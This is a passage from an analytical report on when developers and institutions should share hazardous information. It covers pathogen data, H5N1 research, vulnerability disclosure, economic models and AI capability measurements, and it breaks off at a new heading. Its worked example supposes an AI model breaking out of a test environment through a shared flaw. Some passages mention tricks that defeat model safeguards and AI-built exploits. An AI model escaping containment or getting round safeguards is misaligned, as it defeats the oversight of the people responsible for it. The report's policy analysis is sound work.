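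In *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), GISAID gives its reasons for ending four such feeds. It accuses one scientist of sharing credentials with other people and says one dashboard let anonymous users download details of more than 17 million viruses. If true, both clearly breached the terms that made depositors willing to share. It says a third developer kept using the feed while leaving a dashboard out of date for long periods. The case against Nextstrain is much weaker. GISAID repeats that people had mostly stopped downloading the packages, but describes no misuse of data. GISAID (2026) still presents all four cases on its home page as examples of non-compliance.

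GISAID offered a compromise that resembles structured access, in which it would run Nextstrain's software on its own computers and hand back the finished trees. Bedford and Neher objected that their methods change continuously and that readers should be able to tell Nextstrain's analyses from other people's. GISAID says the developer accepted the offer in writing but never followed up. By February 2026 the feed had not resumed, and Bedford and Neher had put the GISAID-based trees on hold indefinitely (Bedford and Neher 2026, *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*). They joined members of three other affected projects in a public reply. Nextstrain still updates its trees every week from the fully open archives, but those archives have gaps because many countries deposit mainly in GISAID.

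Rival AI developers that need a neutral body to hold their incident data would face the same trade-off. Conditions on access can persuade reluctant contributors to share, but they also let the custodian cut responders off from the data. The damage in 2025 was limited because the emergency was over.

### A published genome and two delayed papers

The virus's genome was released in January 2020 despite the hazard it posed. Thao and colleagues used the sequence to rebuild the living virus that year, as the scientific review *Yeast goes viral* describes. A capable laboratory therefore no longer needed a patient sample to obtain the virus. This helped researchers who had no samples, and in principle it could have helped someone intending harm.

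Publication was still clearly the right choice. The virus was already spreading from person to person, so withholding the sequence could not have kept it out of circulation. An attacker who rebuilt it would have gained a virus that would soon be available in every large city. Test designers needed the sequence at once, and even a two-week formal review of its hazards would have done more harm than it could have prevented.

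The calculation looked very different in 2011, when two teams studied H5N1, a bird flu that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin tested whether the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Both produced versions that spread this way between ferrets, as Al Jazeera's *قنبلة تولسي غابارد.. هل خلقت أمريكا فيروس كورونا ونشرته للعالم؟* explains. Nobody had found such a virus in nature, so publishing the details could give an attacker something new, though they might also help people monitoring wild bird flu recognise dangerous mutations.

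In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked both teams and the journals Nature and Science to publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. It wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to scientists and officials who needed them. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments the following month. A WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up a system for sharing the full papers quickly and favoured publication in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

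The original alarm may have been excessive, since the revised version of Fouchier's paper made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and most of the board found the remaining risk acceptable. Alternatively, the board may have had to choose between releasing the full results to everyone and releasing them to no one, because there was no channel for sharing them with a limited group. Both explanations have some truth in them, but the split vote suggests that a third of the board still saw a serious hazard in the results. For that minority, the lack of a restricted channel mattered a great deal. In March 2012, the US government adopted a policy for reviewing the dual-use research it funds, so that officials could examine the risks before a finished paper reached a journal.

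An AI flaw that attackers are already exploiting resembles the coronavirus genome, while a method for defeating safeguards that only one laboratory has found is closer to the ferret studies. But the H5N1 panel could spend months on its decision because no outbreak was under way. Responders in an AI emergency might have only hours to decide who should see a dangerous new technique, which is too little time to build a channel for restricted sharing.

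### The unfinished annex on pathogen sharing

Governments have since tried to agree on terms for sharing before the next pandemic. The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). The annex is meant to guarantee rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and, in return, fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

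Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* describes the deadlock at the May 2026 assembly. Developed countries wanted fast access to pathogen data, in some versions anonymously, and resisted requiring every user to sign an enforceable contract. Developing countries feared they would give up their data with no enforceable claim on the resulting products. The dispute also involves commercial secrecy. Poorer states hope to obtain manufacturing know-how, while Europe wants to protect its drug makers' intellectual property, according to e15's *Vakcíny jen pro bohaté*, a Czech account of the talks.

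*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), an analysis for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, describes two competing designs under discussion in July. The Africa Group's model would leave samples and raw data under the control of the countries that supply them and bind users by contract early on. The European Union's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with several kinds of access. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, recognised databases, and identifiers that trace a sequence back to its sample. They differ on whether users must register and whether they may download raw data. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that heavy obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow it down and lead users to bypass the system.

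Some opponents of anonymous access to sequences argue instead that it makes misuse more likely, especially as AI and synthetic biology advance. A letter of February 2026, reproduced in Third World Network's *Scientists Warn of Critical Biosecurity Gaps in Pandemic Agreement* (2026), makes this argument and asks for verified identities and logs of use. The concern is reasonable, though registration would do more to trace a culprit than to stop one with respectable credentials. Registration would also help developing countries enforce their claims to benefits, and Third World Network, which signed the letter, campaigns for those claims. It is hard to tell how much of the demand comes from fear of misuse and how much from the wish for a fairer bargain.

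There is also no obvious place to keep the data. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) argues that a treaty can't depend on GISAID, an unaccountable private body that can restrict access on its own. It also criticizes the government-run archives, which allow anonymous downloads and could suffer in a political dispute, and regards Pathoplexus, a newer database run by scientists, as promising but small. It recommends a WHO-run database with open but traceable access, under principles that its authors proposed. GISAID told the negotiators that registration protects contributors and helps keep out falsified data.

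Negotiators were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" in September 2026 (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The ninth round ended on 13 November, again without an annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that member states said they had made significant progress and planned three more rounds for January, February and March. They now aim to finish by May 2027, a year later than planned. The United States, which has left the WHO, will not be bound by the result.

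Countries have kept sharing genomes despite the deadlock. In November 2026 GISAID was still receiving them, including those from new human cases of H5N1 in Washington State. Scientists can share a great deal by habit and individual decision while their governments disagree about the rules. Governments have struggled to agree on a duty to share because those who hold the information want something enforceable in return. AI developers would probably bargain in the same way. They might ask for protection from lawsuits or a promise that rivals will disclose as much, and they would have more commercial value at stake than a health ministry does when it uploads a genome.

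## Theory: when rivals share, and when sharing does harm

Companies, like governments, can want something enforceable in return for information. Economists found much the same problem among companies around 2003, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, where competitors tell one another about break-ins and how to prevent them.

### Free-riding on a rival's security

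Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled such a club with two firms. Each firm would lose L dollars if someone breached its data. It spends x dollars on security and passes a fraction θ of what it learns to the other. Spending by either firm lowers the probability P of a breach, with diminishing returns, but a partner's spending helps only to the extent that the partner shares. Each firm wants to minimise P × L + x, its expected loss plus its spending. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rivalry, so neither firm wins customers when the other is hacked, and any reluctance to share must have a subtler cause.

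If the club can enforce a fixed level of sharing, each firm's total expected cost falls in every version of the model. In the simplest version, each firm spends less and is exactly as secure as before. In other versions, the firms become more secure or slightly less. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firms still spend less than would be best for them together, because neither takes into account how its spending benefits the other.

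Sharing breaks down once each firm chooses its own level of sharing, θ. If firm A shares more, firm B can spend less on security, and B then has less knowledge to share in return. This leaves A worse off, so it shares less, and B reasons the same way. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither firm can improve on alone, is no sharing at all. Calling it the only one is slightly too strong, because in their equation A's penalty for sharing is proportional to what B shares, so A loses nothing by sharing if B shares nothing. The model is therefore better at explaining why exchanges between rivals break down than why a company would refuse to give a one-way warning.

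Their remedy is for the club to charge each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, less a fixed rebate equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. A firm that withholds a useful defence then pays for the losses this causes others. This would be difficult to run, because the club would have to verify everyone's losses and know how likely each breach was. Gordon and colleagues also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% told a sharing centre. That fits the prediction, but fear of bad publicity, which the model leaves out, would also explain it.

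In AI, this model best fits techniques and remedies that cost money to find, such as a test that draws out dangerous behaviour or a method for spotting copies of an escaped model. A developer that expects to receive a rival's test has less reason to pay for its own. The model fits alerts badly, because an alert is mostly a by-product of something going wrong.

### When competition encourages sharing

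Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, bring rivalry back into the model and reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices for similar products. Sharing is risky because a leak from the sharing group can drive away the sharer's customers. A company called Next Generation Software Services alleged such a leak in January 2003, when it claimed that CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, had passed its findings to third parties. The company later cut ties with CERT.

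Sharing also makes the rival's product more attractive to buyers. This can still benefit the sharer, because a rival with stronger demand raises its price, and the sharer can then raise its own. Firms share more when their products are more interchangeable, because both would lose more in a price war. Larger firms also share more, because an improvement in security pays off over more sales.

This holds only if sharing raises demand for the partner's product, which Gal-Or and Ghose call a positive demand spillover. If sharing lowers that demand, neither firm shares anything. One firm's security spending also mustn't draw away too many of the other's customers. The incentive to share weakens if the shared knowledge cuts the rival's cost per unit sold, because the rival can then charge less than the sharer.

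Firms that share information still share less than would maximise their joint profits, and even that amount is less than would be best once customers are counted. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favour letting competitors coordinate on security, provided they don't use the meetings to fix prices. The risk of price-fixing is the reasonable core of the antitrust worry about AI companies.

A tested safeguard or a remedy fits this model fairly well, since it could make every developer's product more trustworthy. An alert probably doesn't, because news that one company's agents broke out of a test might make customers wary of everyone's agents, and in the model firms stay silent when the spillover is negative. The model also assumes that firms compete on price. AI developers do, but they also compete to be first with the next advance, and weaker price competition would do little for a company that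 expects to lose that race.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skimping on safety. The model also includes enmity, e, which runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

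The chance of disaster depends heavily on what the teams know about capabilities. If no team knows even its own capability, all choose the same safety level, and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams reduce safety to stay competitive. If every capability is public, a leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so it is careful only when it is well ahead. For two teams, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

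| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less hostile, cutting corners matters more (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but the order of private and public knowledge reverses between them. Among less hostile teams, when cutting corners brings a large advantage, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so more information does not always mean more danger.

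The information in this model is only about capability. Every team already knows exactly how much risk it runs by skipping precautions, so no team can learn anything from a warning. The result is relevant to sharing test scores for unreleased models, weights, and logs that reveal how strong a system is, but it isn't an argument against telling a rival that a safeguard failed.

Real alerts often combine a warning with information about capabilities. A report that an unreleased model escaped its test environment is a warning, but rivals also learn from it that the developer has a model able to escape. The developer could leave out details such as what else the model can do and keep most of the warning. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technologies and merging projects to reduce enmity, since less enmity lowers the risk in every case they consider. They concede that secrecy can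 make it harder to build trust.

### What makes true information harmful

These models leave out attackers who learn from what firms share, except that Gal-Or and Ghose include a leakage cost to the sharer. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives a vocabulary for that problem, sorting harmful truths partly by the form in which they spread. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no details, because a suitably prepared reader can fill them in, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public, because someone planning harm has countless options and benefits from learning which ones worry experts.

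Model weights are a data hazard. If one sentence can explain a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, the trick is an idea hazard, and a company removes little of the danger by deleting the exact wording from its report. Even a bare alert can draw attention to a weak point, and so can clumsy secrecy. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

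Bostrom also sorts information hazards by effect. "Enemy hazards" strengthen someone who might do harm. "Competitiveness hazards" strengthen a rival, and the loss of intellectual property is a special case. By this definition, commercial secrecy also guards against an information hazard, though one that falls mostly on the company. Bostrom points out that even a criminal faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is. A developer could therefore truthfully call its logs hazardous without saying who is at risk.

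Another difficulty arises when several people hold the same information and any of them can release it. Suppose ten companies know of a flaw whose publication would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. In this situation, known as the unilateralist's curse, the holder most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone. The problem reverses if all ten have to agree before publication, because the most worried company then decides. A closed group that requires unanimous consent will therefore probably share too little. Holders can reduce the problem by consulting one another and giving weight to the others' conclusions.

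Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest that each researcher deciding whether to publish should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question would replace the argument, which researchers often use to defend publication, that another group would soon publish the same thing.

### Software flaws and flaws without a patch

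Much of the argument about openness in AI borrows from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from the handling of software flaws. Critics used the same analogy against the company. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the weights was futile, and one of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

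Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides borrowed too freely. In their framework, publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have found it anyway. It helps defenders if they also lacked the knowledge and a good fix exists that is easy to spread. The people who benefit most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, and who they are depends on what is published. A scientific insight mainly helps strong groups that nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker groups, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

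Software flaws are good candidates for disclosure by these standards. Attackers can often find them independently, and programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, although he saw no simple and complete countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would be worse still, because it wouldn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

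*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the wait before publishing a software flaw as a way to influence the vendor. The length of the protected period that a body such as CERT gives the vendor affects how quickly and how well the vendor writes the patch. Vendors left alone tend to patch more slowly than is best for society, because much of the damage falls on their customers. The best policy is to shorten the period enough to hurry the vendor, while weighing that against the exposure of users who have no patch yet, so no single number of days suits every case.

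*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds a further condition. It models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update. Disclosure can be the best policy in this game only if the hacker needs little effort to search for flaws that nobody has yet reported. If searching takes a lot of effort, keeping the flaw secret protects users. AI models that make flaws easier to find should therefore strengthen the case for prompt disclosure, at least in ordinary software.

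A disclosure deadline is useful only if a patch is possible. Otherwise, it just sets the date on which attackers learn about the flaw. In AI, whether a patch is possible depends largely on who holds the model. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can sometimes fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas users of ordinary software may put off installing an update. If the model is open-weight or has escaped, nobody can patch all the copies, so defenders have to strengthen whatever the model attacks.

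The vulnerability is sometimes in software, but it can also be in the human body or in ordinary trust between people. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody would want to eliminate. Automatic detection only partly solves the problem. A University of Washington team that built Grover, a generator of fake news, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector trained on many of them.

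Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would be bad for security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were writing in 2020, when the main worries were fake text and cloned voices. An AI agent that breaks into computers attacks systems that engineers can patch, so the software analogy fits that sort of incident better than it fit the earlier worries. But patching those systems doesn't fix the agent. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the danger is an accident rather than an attack, a key remedy is to repair the technology itself. Only the developer can repair a closed model, so publication helps mainly by putting pressure on the developer or letting outsiders suggest fixes.

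### A worked example with invented figures

A simple rule combines most of these considerations. An item is worth sharing with a group if V > p × M + C, where V is the item's protective value to the members, p is the probability that it reaches an attacker, M is the extra harm the attacker would then do, and C is the sender's own loss from sharing it.

Suppose a developer catches one of its models breaking out of a test through a flaw that many companies' systems share. The developer could send an alert, the technique the model used, or the model's weights to the public, to ten vetted firms or to one government. All figures are invented, and money amounts are in millions of dollars. Each private recipient leaks with an independent probability of 2%, so the probability of a leak, p, is 2% for the government, 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% for the ten firms and 100% for the public. Attackers would do extra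 harm of 10 with the alert, 200 with the technique and 5,000 with the weights. The last column assumes that the developer feels only a tenth of everyone else's gains and losses but all of its own cost.

| Item and audience | Protective value | Expected misuse | Sender's cost | Net for society | Net for the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, public | 100 | 10 | 20 | 70 | −11 |
| Alert, ten firms | 60 | 2 | 8 | 50 | −2 |
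| Alert, one government | 30 | 0 | 1 | 29 | 2 |
| Technique, public | 120 | 200 | 15 | −95 | −23 |
| Technique, ten firms | 90 | 37 | 10 | 43 | −5 |
| Technique, one government | 20 | 4 | 3 | 13 | −1 |
| Weights, public | 400 | 5,000 | 1,000 | −5,600 | −1,460 |
| Weights, ten firms | 250 | 915 | 600 | −1,265 | −666 |
| Weights, one government | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | −40 |

On these figures, the alert should go to everyone, the technique to the ten firms, and the weights to a government that can test countermeasures on them. Different numbers could easily change the answer, particularly for the weights, but the general pattern is fairly robust. From the alert to the technique to the weights, the harm from misuse grows much faster than the protective value, so the best audience gets smaller. A single policy of openness or secrecy for all information about the incident would get at least one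 of the items wrong.

Without intervention, the developer would tell the government about the breakout and keep everything else secret. If it bore everyone's gains and losses, roughly as it would under the charge that Gordon and colleagues propose, its preferences would match society's. Legal protection might be enough if the aim were only to have the developer alert the public. If protection meant the developer lost 5 instead of 20 by telling the public, it would gain 4 overall, compared with 2 from telling the government.

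The society column is weighted in the developer's favour, because it includes the sender's full loss even though rivals gain part of it. Leaving that loss out altogether doesn't change the best audience for any of the three items.

Private incentives can also favour too much openness. An outside researcher who finds the same technique might gain 30 in reputation by publishing it. If she too feels a tenth of everyone else's gains and losses, she gains 22 overall (12 − 20 + 30), while society, including her, loses 50 (120 − 200 + 30).

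The technique and the weights are both sensitive to leaks, as the net values for society show.

| Leak probability per recipient | Technique, ten firms | Technique, one government | Weights, one government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 | 15 | 100 |
| 2% | 43 | 13 | 50 |
| 5% | 0 | 7 | −100 |
| 10% | −50 | −3 | −350 |

Once each recipient's leak probability rises a little above 4%, one government becomes a better recipient for the technique than ten firms. Above 8.5%, the developer should keep the technique to itself. The ten firms lose their advantage quickly because a leak from any one of them is enough to expose the technique. Real leaks may not be independent, however, and a government may attract more determined spies than a company does. The leak probability hardly matters for the alert, since the best audience is already the public. Giving the weights to the ten firms fails the test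 even if nobody leaks, because the commercial cost of 600 exceeds the protective value of 250. A leak-proof channel would remove the hazard, but commercial secrecy would still be an obstacle to sharing the weights.

Two other assumptions matter as much as the leak rate: that the recipients can fix the flaw, and that attackers don't already have the technique. If no patch exists and the technique is worth only 20 to the ten firms instead of 90, telling them causes a net harm of 27. If there is a 90% chance that attackers already have the technique, the expected extra harm from publishing falls from 200 to 20, and telling the public has a higher net benefit (85) than telling the ten firms (76). The coronavirus genome was roughly such a case in January 2020.

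## Measurements of what secrecy protects and what disclosure risks

Applying the rule that an item is worth sharing if V > p × M + C requires empirical estimates. Researchers have measured parts of it separately: how much a model helps an untrained person with dangerous laboratory work, how soon attackers use a software flaw after it becomes public, and how long a developer stays ahead of its competitors.

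### AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, as Thao and colleagues did with the coronavirus in 2020. One group of 76 had the ordinary internet. The other 77 participants also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

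Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 people without it (6.6%) managed this. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. Its members also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

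The main result doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative, but they chose that analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were.

The trial also puts a rough upper limit on the risk of disclosing a trick for defeating a model's safeguards. Someone who learns the trick gains, at most, the unfiltered model that the AI group had from the start. Such a trick therefore probably gave a novice using a mid-2025 model only a modest extra chance of success. Even a slightly higher chance of a pandemic, however, could outweigh the benefit of publishing.

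Later models may be able to help much more. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. They point to newer biology systems that make fewer errors with DNA sequences, where the trial's models performed poorly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now beat its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%. But the trial showed that high scores on written questions are a poor guide to success in the lab, so these scores can't establish how much later models would help either.

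The trial's design limits the conclusions in other ways too. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they didn't have to join the steps into one continuous project. But someone with more training might benefit more from a model than a novice could. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, though the funders had no authority over its design.

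### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Older research found large harms from both secrecy and disclosure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) recounts a 2012 study of 18 software flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and most victims had no chance to protect themselves because they had not been told of the flaws. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

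In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tracked about 100,000 flaws that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, looking for evidence of attacks until late October 2026. The first row of the table covers 13 large American organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, that later joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to a powerful model.

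| Whose software | Flaws exploited | Of those, already exploited at publication | Median days from publication to first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 2.4% | 57% | 0 |
| 26 other large firms outside China | 1.4% | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 1.6% | 25% | 175 |
| All other firms | 1.5% | 41% | 17 |

Mosk attributes the long Chinese delay to slow detection. Most of the exploited Chinese flaws were in products such as routers and cameras, and few appeared in the US government's catalogue. The median therefore depends on both how fast attackers move and how closely anyone is watching for attacks.

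Very few flaws had any known attack, and only about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws were already under attack when they became public. But any sign that attackers are already using a flaw removes most of the case for secrecy, so a developer deciding how long to keep a warning private should weigh such signs heavily.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a far more alarming trend from a dataset called the Zero Day Clock. The median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025–26. Part of this fall is probably an artefact, because the recent figures leave out attacks that haven't happened yet. The same bias made the early delays in sharing coronavirus genomes look too short. *Certifying Ghosts* concedes that the data don't prove that AI caused the change.

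The dates of first exploitation are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For about two-thirds of them, the earliest date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. First-hand observations, mostly from decoy computers, supplied only 875 dates. Where the evidence of exploitation came after disclosure, the median gap was 298 days. This figure covers flaws of all ages, so it doesn't contradict the Zero Day Clock's recent median of zero. Setting a disclosure deadline from either number would be unwise.

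### AI and the gap between a fix and an attack

AI has more clearly shortened the step from a published fix to a working attack. An attacker can compare a program before and after a fix to work out what was wrong with it. This used to require scarce expertise in reverse engineering. Anthropic gave 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of them without human help. The model also built 8 full attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, where the source code isn't public. The two sets of targets are too different for a fair comparison, but withholding the source code didn't prevent these attacks.

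Anthropic was testing its own closed model, which few people could use. By October 2026 an open-weight model could do some of the same work. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox fixes into one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

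Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). If a model can reconstruct the flaw from the fix, this common compromise protects those people much less. A remedy for an AI incident could have the same problem, since a patch for the flaw that let an agent escape also shows other agents and their users where the flaw was.

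These tests measure what models can do. The evidence on actual attacks is more reassuring. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, and Mosk compared the participating firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The participants more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Public exploit code for their products also increased by about two-thirds. But the number of their flaws that attackers exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month after the launch.

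The share of flaws exploited therefore fell, but Mosk calls this decline only suggestive and attributes it to the additional flaws being ones that nobody was attacking. The numbers are so small that they rule out only a doubling of attacks, so a moderate rise or fall is still possible. More importantly, attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, so defenders had the better model during the period studied, and most of the flaws they found were still private. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month.

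Defenders still need time to write the fixes. The Zero Day Initiative passes on flaws found by outside researchers, and before the launch, only 28% of those it reported to the Glasswing firms were fixed within 90 days. The firms can probably move faster in an emergency. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws where the evidence of a fix came after the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. That sample may favour well-documented cases, because only 15.7% of the flaws they studied had any dated evidence of a fix.

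A fix protects only the people who install it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Google's count of 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was available, but argues that much of the exploitation in corporate break-ins still targets known flaws that someone was slow to patch.

These figures support different waiting periods for different situations. If nobody is using a flaw and a fix is on the way, a few months of silence will often be safe. Once the fix is public, users may have only days to install it. A flaw that an AI agent has used to escape is harder to classify, because a model has already exploited it even though there may be no human attacker. Other models of similar ability might find it too, so the developer should probably treat the flaw as already in use and warn the affected companies at once.

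### How long a developer's lead lasts

Closed models keep their lead over open-weight ones for months rather than years. Most measurements of this lag count back from an open-weight model's release to the date when a closed model first performed as well.

| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
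| Cyber skills, AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Separate cyber tasks, AISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 5 and 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the four-month average lag corresponds to 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, instead used 70 hacking tasks and a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. Its headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, the DeepSeek model did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time.

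AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A joint test in July by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, suggested that the hardest skills take longer to spread. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The model never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, so it could already threaten a small, badly defended company.

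The size of the lag depends heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though it notes that poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, adds that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models with simple tools instead of the software that developers trained them to use.

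With a lag of four to seven months, withholding a model's weights gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders who have the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If most reported flaws take more than 90 days to fix, the lag is long enough for roughly one round of repairs. It doesn't justify treating the capability as permanently contained. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners access, but two weeks is far too short for a round of repairs.

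If a competitor will match a capability in a few months anyway, a developer that reveals the method behind it loses at most those months of advantage, and probably less if the method is only one ingredient. That should limit the sender's cost, C, for many technical details in an incident report. But this lag exists while developers are keeping their methods secret, so we can't infer from it how long a lead would last if they published everything. A model may also earn most of its money during those few months, so giving away its weights could be expensive even if the lag is short.

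Closed developers also compete with one another. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index, differences well within its margin of error. These three companies would have learned very little from knowing roughly how capable each other's released models were. A lead in one skill can be much larger. Mosk reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 on a test of exploit development, against 41 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also finds a major advance. Secrecy about how Anthropic achieved that lead would protect more commercial value, and more safety, than secrecy about its general methods.

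### Copying a model through its answers

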